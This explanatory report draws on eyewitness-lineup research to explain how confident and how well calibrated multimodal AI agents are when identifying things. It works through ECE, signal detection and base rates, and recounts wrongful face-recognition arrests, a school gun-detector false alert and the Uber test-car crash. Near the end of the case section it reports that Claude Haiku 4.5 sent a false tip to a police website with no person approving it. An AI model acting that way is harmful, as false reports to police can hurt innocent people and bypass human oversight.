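# Calibration of Entity Identification by Multimodal Agents: Lessons from Eyewitness Research

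## What does it mean for an agent to identify something, and to be calibrated about it?

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in images, sound or video along with text and then acts by moving a body, operating software or sending an alert. Much of what it does depends on identification, which means deciding what kind of thing something is, or which particular person or object it is. Acting on a mistaken identification can lead to a wrong delivery, a collision or an arrest, so it is important to know how confident the agent was and how reliable that confidence was.

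Psychologists have studied a closely related problem for decades. An eyewitness sees a stranger, often briefly, and later picks someone out for the police and says how sure they are. The police and courts must then decide how to act on that. Eyewitness researchers have measured when a witness's confidence deserves trust and which ways of questioning witnesses lead to fewer errors. Machine learning researchers have their own measures of confidence, and much of the mathematics is the same. Applying the witness procedures to machines is still mostly a proposal.

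### Robots, website software and cameras

Robots are the most literal case. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's current model for robots, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into motor commands. *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Humanoid robots called Apollo 2 grasped loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in designated containers, with a 96% success rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a separate "embodied reasoning" model ran the workflow. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model of this reasoning type as a way to enable robots to understand video and organise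 a task.

Sorting brackets is partly an identification problem, since a robot that mistakes one type of bracket for another will put it in the wrong box. But the 96% success rate covers the whole job, so dropped brackets count as failures along with misidentified ones. A success rate alone also does not show whether the robot was less confident when it failed.

An agent that operates websites receives a picture of the page, or the code behind it, and produces clicks and keystrokes. To pay an invoice, it must find the right supplier among several with similar names and tell the bank's real login page from an imitation.

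A camera system that sends alerts does even less by itself and leaves the rest to people. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert's gun-detection system to analyse footage from over 7,000 cameras, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. In October 2025 the system flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that armed police handcuffed and searched the student. The student told The Baltimore Banner that the police found only the packet.

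### Four identification tasks

The gun detector's task is to classify an object by kind. It has to determine whether the object is a gun, but not which gun it is.

Verifying a claimed identity is a different task because it involves only one claim and one comparison. For example, someone at the door says she is the person the parcel is addressed to, and a delivery robot compares her face with the one photograph on file. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) calls this 1:1 matching. It can produce a false match, which accepts two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, which treats two images of one person as images of two people.

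Sometimes an agent has to choose among known candidates. For example, a care robot in a flat with four residents has to hand a pill box to the right resident. If nobody else can be in the flat, the robot can choose the resident who looks most like the photograph on the box. It may confuse two of them, but the right resident is always one of the four.

In open-set identification, the right answer may not be among the candidates at all. The standard example is a police face search, or 1:N matching, which Merino and colleagues describe step by step. Investigators take a still of an unknown person from a video, called the probe. Software compares the probe with every image in a gallery, a database of faces with names attached, and gives each pair a similarity score. The score is the algorithm's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. The software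 puts the most similar images on a candidate list, and a human analyst picks from the list or rejects all of it. In one Michigan investigation, the gallery held about 49 million images, and each of two algorithms returned 243 candidates.

This is the hardest of the tasks, for two reasons. First, the system has to find the best candidate and then judge whether the match is good enough. A program set to return the most similar images will return them even if the person is not in the gallery.

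The other reason is that chance resemblances accumulate. Suppose a system wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000 when it compares two faces, and suppose the person sought is not in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ faces is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^N.$$

For a gallery of 1,000 faces that is about 1%. For 100,000 faces it is 63%. In a gallery of 49 million, the system would produce around 490 false matches on average. An error rate that is excellent for checking a claim at a door is hopeless for a search of that size. (The figures are invented, and real comparisons are not independent, but the direction is right.)

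Open-set identification is also the task that agents meet most often outside a test. A robot has no complete list of the people who might enter a room. The addressee may be out, the mug a robot was sent to fetch may be in the dishwasher, and the customer record an agent was told to update may never have existed. Naming an object's kind also becomes an open-set task when the object belongs to none of the available categories. If a designer treats such cases as a choice among known candidates, the agent cannot give the correct answer, "none of these".

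### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1, or a phrase such as "fairly sure", that accompanies an identification and expresses how likely it is to be right. There are several ways to read such a number from a model, and they can disagree. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments at that confidence that are right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the condition for perfect calibration as

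$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c)=c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a robot reports 80% confidence on a group of trials, it should succeed on 80% of them. Zollo and Zemel were concerned with whether simulated robots completed their tasks. The definition carries over to identification if $Y=1$ means that the identification was correct.

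Real systems miss this condition, and the usual measure of how far they miss it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts a system's answers into bins by confidence, works out the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and takes the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{N_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $N_m$ is the number of answers in bin $B_m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of zero.

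Two results in *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) show how ECE behaves, though the models are old and the results provide little evidence about current ones. LLaVA-13B answered 43.1% of a set of text questions correctly, with an average confidence of 73.9%. Its ECE was 30.8 percentage points, exactly the difference between those two averages, which is what happens when a model is overconfident in every bin. On questions about images, Qwen-VL-Chat had nearly equal accuracy (76.2%) and average confidence (75.5%), but its ECE was 7.9 points because it was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. In the worst bin, accuracy and confidence differed by 19.3 points.

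ECE is itself an average, so it can be low even when an agent is badly overconfident in the cases where it acts. Suppose an agent acts only on identifications in its most confident bin, which holds 5% of the total, and its confidence there is 40 points too high. The bin adds only 2 points to the ECE, so a tester who looked only at the overall figure could approve the agent without noticing the problem.

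### Why calibration is not enough

A system that makes 100 identifications, reports 50% confidence in each, and gets 50 right is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence scores are useless for deciding which identifications to act on, because they are the same for right and wrong ones.

Now take another system that is also right on 50 out of 100. On half of its identifications it says "99%", and 45 of those 50 are right. On the rest it says "80%", and only 5 of those 50 are right. This system is badly overconfident. Its ECE is

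$$0.5\times|0.90-0.99|+0.5\times|0.10-0.80|=0.395,$$

or 39.5 points. But its confidence separates right from wrong very well, and someone who acted only on the "99%" answers would be right nine times out of ten.

The overconfident system is better because its fault is easy to repair. Anyone with a record of past cases can relabel "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 10%, which reduces the ECE to zero. Standard recalibration methods do much the same with a smooth curve. Platt scaling, which Zollo and Zemel describe, fits such a curve to trials with known outcomes and changes only the robot's reported confidence, not its actions. Relabelling can't help the system that always outputs "50%", because every case has the same label.

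Zollo and Zemel also discuss the Brier score, which penalizes both faults. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The system whose confidence is always 50% scores 0.25. The overconfident system scores 0.34 before relabelling and 0.09 after.

### Evidence, criterion and base rate

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and which psychologists adopted for perception and memory, models how these numbers arise. It represents the strength of the evidence for a match as a position on a horizontal line, with weak evidence on the left and strong evidence on the right. The wrong candidates that a system meets form a bell-shaped curve along this line, and the right candidates form another curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some strangers closely resemble the person sought and some photographs of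 the right person are poor likenesses.

Discriminability, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sigma},$$

where each $\mu$ is the position of a peak and $\sigma$ is the width of the hills (the simplest version gives both the same width). The decision criterion is a vertical line drawn across the picture. The system makes an identification when the evidence falls to the right of it, and otherwise declines.

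If the peak for wrong candidates is at 0 and the peak for right ones is at 2, then $d'=2$. With the criterion at 1, the system accepts 84% of right candidates and 16% of wrong ones. Moving the criterion to 2 cuts false acceptances to 2.3%, but the system then accepts only half of the right candidates. A stricter criterion always rejects more right candidates along with the wrong ones. Avoiding that loss requires better evidence. If the peaks were 3 apart, a criterion at 2 would accept 84% of right candidates and still only 2.3% of wrong ones.

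Confidence adds further lines to the same picture. An agent might identify a candidate when the evidence exceeds 1, and do so with high confidence when it exceeds 2. High confidence is informative here because few wrong candidates have evidence that strong, but some do. In signal detection terms, the crisp packet was one of these. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted by Campus Safety, attributed that alert to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it.

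An agent can also become miscalibrated when the evidence gets weaker but its thresholds for reporting confidence stay the same. Blurring an image makes matches and non-matches harder to tell apart, so confidence should fall. Merino and colleagues tested this by asking people to compare a clear photograph of a face with a degraded one, using pairs selected to be difficult. When the degraded face had only 10 pixels between the pupils, participants were right 50.7% of the time, about chance, but their confidence was 77%. At 5 pixels, accuracy fell to 35.9%, while confidence fell only to 70.7%.

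The two hills don't show the base rate, which is how often the person or object sought is present among the cases tested. Suppose $d'$ and the high-confidence criterion both stay at 2, and the system is tested on 1,000 cases. If the target is present in 500 of them, the system makes about 250 correct high-confidence identifications and 11 false ones, so 96% are right. If the target is present in only 10, it makes 5 correct identifications and about 23 false ones, so 18% are right. Only the base rate differs between the two runs, yet a confidence of 96% that was calibrated in the first would be far too high in the second.

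Calibration is therefore a property of a system in a particular setting, since settings differ in how often the target is present. The part a sorting robot is looking for is usually on the line, while almost none of the objects a school's cameras record are guns.

### What a lineup is

Police face the same difficulties when they ask a witness to identify someone, and their main tool is the lineup. A lineup is a set of faces or photographs, often six, containing one suspect and several fillers. The suspect is the person the police think may have committed the crime, and may or may not be the culprit. A filler is someone who broadly fits the witness's description but whom the police know to be innocent of the crime.

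| The witness | If the suspect is guilty | If the suspect is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| picks the suspect | correct identification | false identification |
| picks a filler | known error | known error |
| picks nobody | missed culprit | correct rejection |

The top row is the dangerous one because the police cannot tell at the time whether an identification of the suspect is correct. When a witness picks a filler, everyone else knows at once that it is a mistake. Fillers also make a guess less likely to implicate the suspect. A witness with no useful memory who picks at random from a fair lineup of six will, on average, pick a filler five times out of six. If the police had shown that witness only the suspect's photograph and asked "is this him?", every mistaken "yes" would have implicated the suspect.

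A lineup is a small open-set identification task, since the culprit may not be in it. Researchers who stage mock crimes know who the culprit is, so they can build target-absent tests, in which the right answer is "none of these", and count how often witnesses pick someone anyway. They can also sort the choices by confidence and calculate suspect-identification accuracy, which is the share of suspect identifications that are of the guilty person. In real cases, that share depends on the base rate, the proportion of lineups in which the police suspect is the culprit.

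When an agent compares a face with a single record, or a shape with the category "gun", there are no fillers for a wrong guess to land on, so nothing exposes it as a guess. The agent has a confidence figure, and someone has to decide when that confidence justifies an action. The decision must depend partly on how much harm a mistake would do, which is little if a bracket goes in the wrong box and a great deal if armed police respond. It also depends on how often identifications made with that confidence, in that setting, have turned out to be right.

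## How have mistaken machine identifications led to harm?

The best-documented cases involve single-purpose systems, such as face-search programs, a gun detector and the perception software of a test car. People usually decided what to do with the output, and none of the cases below involved a general multimodal agent that looked, decided and acted by itself. But lawsuits and an accident investigation have documented the steps from image to action in unusual detail, showing where a wrong identification came to be trusted and who could have intervened.

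### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Nine months later the police obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon, a crabber who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never visited Jacksonville Beach.

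The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Dillon's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a New York firm filed in July. It is one side's version. When Dillon first sued in June, the Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment and the two sheriff's offices he was suing did not respond, according to Jacksonville Today's *Faulty facial recognition leads to lawsuit after Jacksonville Beach arrest* (2026). (Readers who look the case up may find him as "Richard", arrested in 2023, in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Both details are wrong.)

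The problems began with a poor image. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance video on a computer screen. The lawyers believe the face search used these photographs rather than frames exported from the video file. The man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed the result to the investigator, Scott O'Connell, who wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. This figure was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The lawyers believe that the email left out the number of candidates, their scores and any warning that the result was only a lead. If the next three people on the list had scored 92, Dillon's 93 would hardly have distinguished him from them.

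The amended complaint does not specify which system produced the score of 93. The ACLU of Florida attributed the search to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's statewide system, which held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Without knowing the system, nobody can check how often its matches with that score have been correct.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon denied any involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell replied that he was convinced. The lawyers say O'Connell never recorded the call in his file.

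In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. Her choice was not independent evidence, because the search had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man she was trying to remember.

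By the time he applied for a warrant, O'Connell had good reasons to doubt the identification. Licence-plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. That is weak evidence, since the cameras can miss a car and Dillon could have travelled another way. The manager's remark about a regular customer is much stronger evidence, because someone who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular anywhere in Jacksonville Beach. According to the complaint, O'Connell left both facts out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and his address. The judge read about the 93% match and the manager's choice, and signed the warrant.

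Deputies arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent a night in jail, then paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

The sheriff's office could have asked for the original video before running the search, and O'Connell could have looked for the scar in the footage. A better check would have been to look for a record of the man's food order, which would not have relied on comparing faces. He collected the food without ordering at the counter, so the lawyers infer that he ordered online or through an app, which could have left a name, a phone number or a payment record. They believe the police never asked for such a record.

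The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that described results from the Pinellas system as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's own determination of identity. But the rule did not explain what that determination involved, so an officer could treat a lineup built around the search result as meeting the requirement.

The ACLU describes two other arrests that followed searches by the same sheriff's office. In March 2026, police arrested Jalil Richardson over a car theft after an "85% match" and a lineup, although he had been at work 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail. In 2015, the software gave a match to Willie Lynch a low confidence score, but an analyst named him to detectives as the likely culprit, sending his photograph and criminal history without the score. Lynch disputed the match.

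### Porcha Woodruff and the warrant nobody could withdraw

Detroit's police had more people checking the machine's results. Judge Judith Levy set out the facts of one case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). In January 2023 a man reported that he had given a lift to a woman he did not know, and that an armed robber had then taken his car. The next day a security camera filmed a woman returning his stolen phone to a petrol station. Officer LaShauntia Oliver sent stills from the video for a face search. The image was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

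The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff. A crime analyst then reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. All three presumably saw the same poor image and the same lookalike, so the second and third opinions added less than they seemed to. Even professional face examiners make errors about 30% of the time on simulated searches, according to the ACLU.

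On the day of the search, the police also had a lead that did not depend on comparing faces. They arrested a man driving the stolen car, who identified the woman in a picture as "Trinidad" and said he was Facebook friends with her. The victim gave the same name that day. Checking the driver's Facebook friends would have provided an independent test of whether the woman was Woodruff.

The police showed the victim a lineup the following day, using an eight-year-old mug shot of Woodruff. He chose her, explaining that he had spent several hours with the woman, and said yes when Oliver asked if he was sure. Hours of exposure should help a witness, but he had also told police that he had been drinking with the woman, had passed out and might have been drugged.

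Oliver then read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy did not consider the mismatch decisive, since a tattoo can be small, faded or covered. But it was still a good reason to look at Woodruff before arresting her. Anyone who did would have noticed that she was eight months pregnant, whereas the victim had described a slim woman.

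Officers arrested her on 16 February. Oliver realised as soon as she saw her that she was the wrong person, and at that point the system should have corrected itself quickly. But Oliver testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant, and she failed to reach the prosecutors by phone. The magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail, by Michigan Public (2025)'s account, and went to hospital with contractions after her release. The charges stood until 7 March, 19 days after the officer in charge of the case had recognised the mistake. (Levy later ruled in Oliver's favour, without deciding whether the face search had tainted the lineup.)

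### Angela Lipps and the wrong photograph

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, was arrested after detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, misunderstood which pictures had been run through face-recognition software. A woman had used a fake identity card during a series of bank thefts around Fargo, and surveillance cameras had filmed her. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through their software, which returned Lipps as a possible lead, and they passed her name to Fargo. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had run the surveillance photographs too.

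Zibolski pointed out that the photograph on a fake ID need not show the person using it. Even a perfect match would therefore have established only whose picture was on the card, not who was standing in the bank, and better calibration of the software would not have changed that.

The Fargo and West Fargo police departments had the same lead. A Fargo detective sought a warrant, but West Fargo police told MPR News that their detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city.

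Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. According to her lawsuit, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. A Tennessee jail held her for several months while the state dealt with alleged probation violations from an older, unrelated case, so the mistaken identification does not explain all of her time in jail. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. She got out on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car.

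The police could have looked for such records before they sought a warrant. The ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler told A&E that they also had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. Nobody notified Fargo's police when Lipps arrived in their local jail. Zibolski said in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) that they could have resolved the matter sooner with that notice.

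Zibolski has since banned his detectives from using West Fargo's system. A new policy, the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, also requires officers to submit every probe image from an incident. The second change addresses the fault more directly because, according to Zibolski, his detectives did not know which image had produced the lead, a mistake they could make with any system.

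### Baltimore County's cancelled alert

In October 2025, a gun detector at a school in Baltimore County flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible gun. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert, correctly found no gun and cancelled it. But the principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the officer stationed at the school, who called the local police. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched the student.

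A better detector or a better way to cancel alerts would have prevented this. The alert and its cancellation reached people separately, and those who acted on the alert had not seen the cancellation. A system that can summon armed police needs cancellations that reach everyone who received the original warning, including anyone who heard it second-hand. The principal or the officer could also have asked the reviewers what they had seen before calling for help.

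Guns rarely appear on school cameras, so most alerts may be false even if the detector is good. That is tolerable if an alert only makes a reviewer look at a picture, but much harder to defend if it can bring armed officers to a child.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software acted on its identification without an analyst's review or a lineup, and the whole sequence took less than six seconds.

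The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. It then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times before settling for a while on "bicycle". The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The repeated changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but stopped using those positions each time the label changed. It kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, when a few seconds of tracking would have shown that she was crossing the car's path.

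The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, a car braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared) from 43 mph for the full 1.2 seconds would hit at about 24 mph.

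Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to make up for that delay, but she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also faulted Uber's safety management. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, which removed a safeguard that did not depend on the software's labels.

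A label that changes several times in three seconds is a sign of uncertainty. The software could have responded by braking gently while it kept tracking Herzberg, without first identifying what she was. Instead, it kept the car at full speed until it calculated that a collision was nearly certain.

### How common are such mistakes?

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face-recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. These cases are useful evidence of how the errors happen, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody has a matching count of the searches and the arrests that followed. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 such arrests, but only 0.01% of 150,000.

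The count of 15 is also incomplete, because some defendants never learn that a face search started the case against them, and some plead guilty or can't afford to sue. But cases that become lawsuits probably involve worse police work than usual, so Dillon's experience may not be typical of what happens after a search.

A trial of live face recognition in Western Australia scanned about 1.38 million faces and raised nine wrong alerts, or about one for every 153,000 faces. No harm was reported from any of them. This very low error rate counts against the idea that face recognition inevitably leads to wrongful arrests.

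The figure doesn't apply to searches like Dillon's, though. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist, which is usually far smaller than a state's collection of driving-licence photographs, and they need not produce an alert when nobody resembles a face on the list. The search programs in the American cases return candidates for an investigator to consider. The rate per face also doesn't show how much an officer should trust an alert. If there were 91 correct alerts alongside the nine wrong ones, 91% of alerts were right, but if there was only one correct alert, the share was 10%, even though the rate of wrong alerts per face was the same.

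These numbers don't measure how often a general multimodal agent would make such a mistake. The cases apply to agents only by analogy, and the analogy may understate the risk in one respect. A sergeant, an investigator, a witness and a judge all had a part in Dillon's case, and any of them might have stopped it, whereas an agent could make the comparison, interpret the score and send the alert itself. Agents can already contact the police. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Whatever led the model to send the tip, no person had to approve it first.

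## When does an eyewitness's confidence predict accuracy?

A witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy when the witness states it at the first identification, from a fair lineup, before anyone has commented on the choice. Under those conditions, about 97% of high-confidence identifications of a suspect are correct if half of the suspects are guilty. Psychologists took decades to reach this view, and for much of that time many of them told courts that confidence was a weak guide to accuracy.

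### Why researchers distrusted confidence

*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions since 1989, and that mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in over 70% of them. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined many of these cases and found that the mistaken witnesses had all been highly confident at trial.

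In early experiments, psychologists showed people a staged crime, gave them a lineup, and calculated the correlation between their confidence and whether they were right. The correlations were generally between 0 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Courts took note of this research, and in 2012 New Jersey adopted jury instructions that called confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

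But the exonerations mostly showed how confident witnesses were in court, long after they had first picked someone out, and confidence can grow a great deal in between. Jennifer Thompson was certain at the 1985 trial where her testimony helped convict Ronald Cotton of rape. When she first chose his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." DNA evidence cleared Cotton after he spent more than ten years in prison.

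Her case seems to be typical. According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, Wixted and his team looked at over 900 exonerations and found reports of the first identification in 208 of them. Only 18 of those reports described a confident misidentification. This suggests that most of the witnesses who made confident mistakes in front of juries had been less sure at first. It doesn't tell us how often confident witnesses are right, because every case ended in a wrongful conviction.

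Early correlations between confidence and accuracy were misleading partly because the studies mixed witnesses who chose someone with witnesses who rejected the whole lineup, and confidence is much less informative for rejections. When Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments in 1995 and kept only the witnesses who chose someone, the average correlation rose to 0.41.

A year later, Juslin and colleagues showed that even perfectly calibrated witnesses can produce a low correlation. Suppose half of a group say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. Nobody could be better calibrated, yet the correlation is only 0.22. For perfectly calibrated witnesses, it equals

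$$r=\frac{\text{standard deviation of confidence}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}=\frac{0.10}{0.46}\approx 0.22.$$

The correlation is low because these witnesses all reported similar levels of confidence. If half of them had reported 0% confidence and been wrong, and the other half had reported 100% and been right, the correlation would be 1. So the correlation depends heavily on how much confidence varies among witnesses, which doesn't matter to a jury deciding whether to believe one witness.

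### What the newer measures count

Researchers next turned to calibration curves, which show the share of correct choices at each level of confidence. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who chose someone with 0–20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time. Accuracy rose this much even though the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people witnesses had to identify.

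A calibration curve counts the choice of a filler as an error, which makes sense for measuring how well witnesses know their own memories. But the police already know that the filler is innocent and won't charge him. A court needs to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty, given that a witness chose him with a certain confidence. In 2015 Laura Mickes proposed confidence-accuracy characteristic analysis, which leaves out filler choices and plots suspect-identification accuracy at each level of confidence.

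If $G$, $I$ and $F$ are the numbers of guilty suspects, innocent suspects and fillers that witnesses chose at a given level of confidence, the two approaches calculate

$$\text{accuracy of all choices}=\frac{G}{G+I+F}, \qquad \text{suspect-identification accuracy}=\frac{G}{G+I}.$$

(Calibration studies often leave out the fillers chosen when the culprit was present, which usually makes little difference.)

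$I$ is hard to count in an experiment because nobody in a target-absent lineup is a real suspect. Researchers can designate one of the innocent faces as the suspect. More often, they divide the total number of choices from target-absent lineups by the number of faces in each lineup, so 60 mistaken choices from lineups of six count as 10 identifications of an innocent suspect. Dividing this way assumes that the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do.

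How well confidence appears to predict accuracy depends greatly on the measure used. Wixted and Wells obtained the original data from three of the 30 experiments that Sporer and colleagues had pooled. Across the three, average suspect-identification accuracy rose from 61% at the lowest confidence to 97% at the highest, although the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, which many readers would call weak.

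Wixted and Wells limit their claim to what they call "pristine" lineups. These contain only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the fillers. The person running the lineup doesn't know which face is the suspect's and warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness states their confidence as soon as they make an identification. Low confidence is a warning sign even when the police have broken some of these rules, but high confidence deserves trust only when they have followed them.

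### Real witnesses in Houston

People in experiments know that their answers won't send anyone to prison, so real witnesses may behave differently. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups*, analysed 348 photo lineups that Houston robbery detectives arranged in 2013. Each lineup included five fillers and one suspect, who was a stranger to the witness, and the officer showing the photographs didn't know which one was the suspect. Witnesses who chose someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low, and 130 chose nobody.

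| Confidence | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Share choosing the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 81% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 46% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 22% |

A witness guessing at random would pick the suspect 17% of the time. Low-confidence witnesses picked the suspect only slightly more often than that, and high-confidence witnesses did so far more often. But nobody knows how many of the 71 suspects in the table were guilty.

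The filler choices can be used to estimate how many of the chosen suspects were innocent. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect stands out no more than any of the five fillers, so guesses should land on suspects about one-fifth as often as on fillers. The 17 confident filler choices therefore imply that three or four confident guesses landed on suspects, some of whom would have been guilty. If half of the lineups contained the culprit, then under the researchers' simplest model about two of the 71 suspects were innocent, which gives an accuracy of 97%. The same method gives 87% for medium confidence and 64% for low.

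That model assumes that a witness either recognises the culprit or guesses. The researchers also used a signal detection model, in which matches vary in strength and the witness applies the decision criteria only to the face that best matches their memory. The results were similar, which is somewhat reassuring because the two models describe memory very differently.

The signal detection model can also estimate how many lineups contained a guilty suspect. Roughly, the filler choices show where witnesses set their criteria. The confidence of the suspect choices then shows how strongly guilty suspects matched the witnesses' memories, and the number of those choices shows how many suspects were guilty. The best fit put guilty suspects in only 35% of the Houston lineups, and a model that fixed the share at 50% fitted the data significantly worse. The usual figure of 97% assumes that half of the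 suspects were guilty. Adjusting it to Houston's estimated base rate of 35% gives about 95%.

Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, tested the method on a laboratory experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which the true base rates (the shares of lineups that contained the culprit) were known. They merged the lineups that contained the culprit with those that didn't, as if the data had come from a police department. The model estimated a base rate of 45% where the true rate was 50%, and 60% where it was 61%.

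The method needs fair lineups, though. In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) found that it worked well when lineups followed recommended practice, but a biased lineup can distort its estimates. Critics have argued that the innocent suspects in Houston may have stood out. Wixted and colleagues had shown 30 of the lineups to people who had read only the witness's description of the culprit. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. That is good evidence that the suspects didn't fit the descriptions better than the fillers did, but an innocent suspect can also resemble the culprit in ways the witness didn't describe.

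Wixted and Mickes later refitted the model, allowing innocent suspects to match witnesses' memories better than fillers did. They found no sign of such a bias, and the estimate stayed at 35%. I think a test with only 348 lineups could miss a small bias.

Detectives' records provide a check that doesn't depend on the models. Officers reported independent evidence of guilt in 97 of the 114 cases where the witness chose the suspect, compared with 67 of the 130 where the witness chose nobody. The share of cases with such evidence also rose with confidence, but that trend was only borderline significant, and officers were judging the evidence in their own cases.

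### The laboratory counts

Ayala and colleagues tested 6,230 people online, using methods close to those used in Houston. Participants saw a culprit at one of five simulated distances, viewed a six-person lineup, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Wixted and Mickes treated ratings of 90 or more as high confidence. When they combined all the lineups and adjusted the base rate to one half, about 97% of high-confidence suspect identifications were correct, the same as the Houston estimate.

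The table below covers the 2,773 participants who saw all six faces at once. The culprit was in 1,390 of these lineups and absent from the other 1,383.

| Confidence | Guilty suspect | Innocent suspect (estimated) | Filler | Correct, counting suspects only | Correct, counting fillers as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 414 | 9 | 60 | 98% | 86% |
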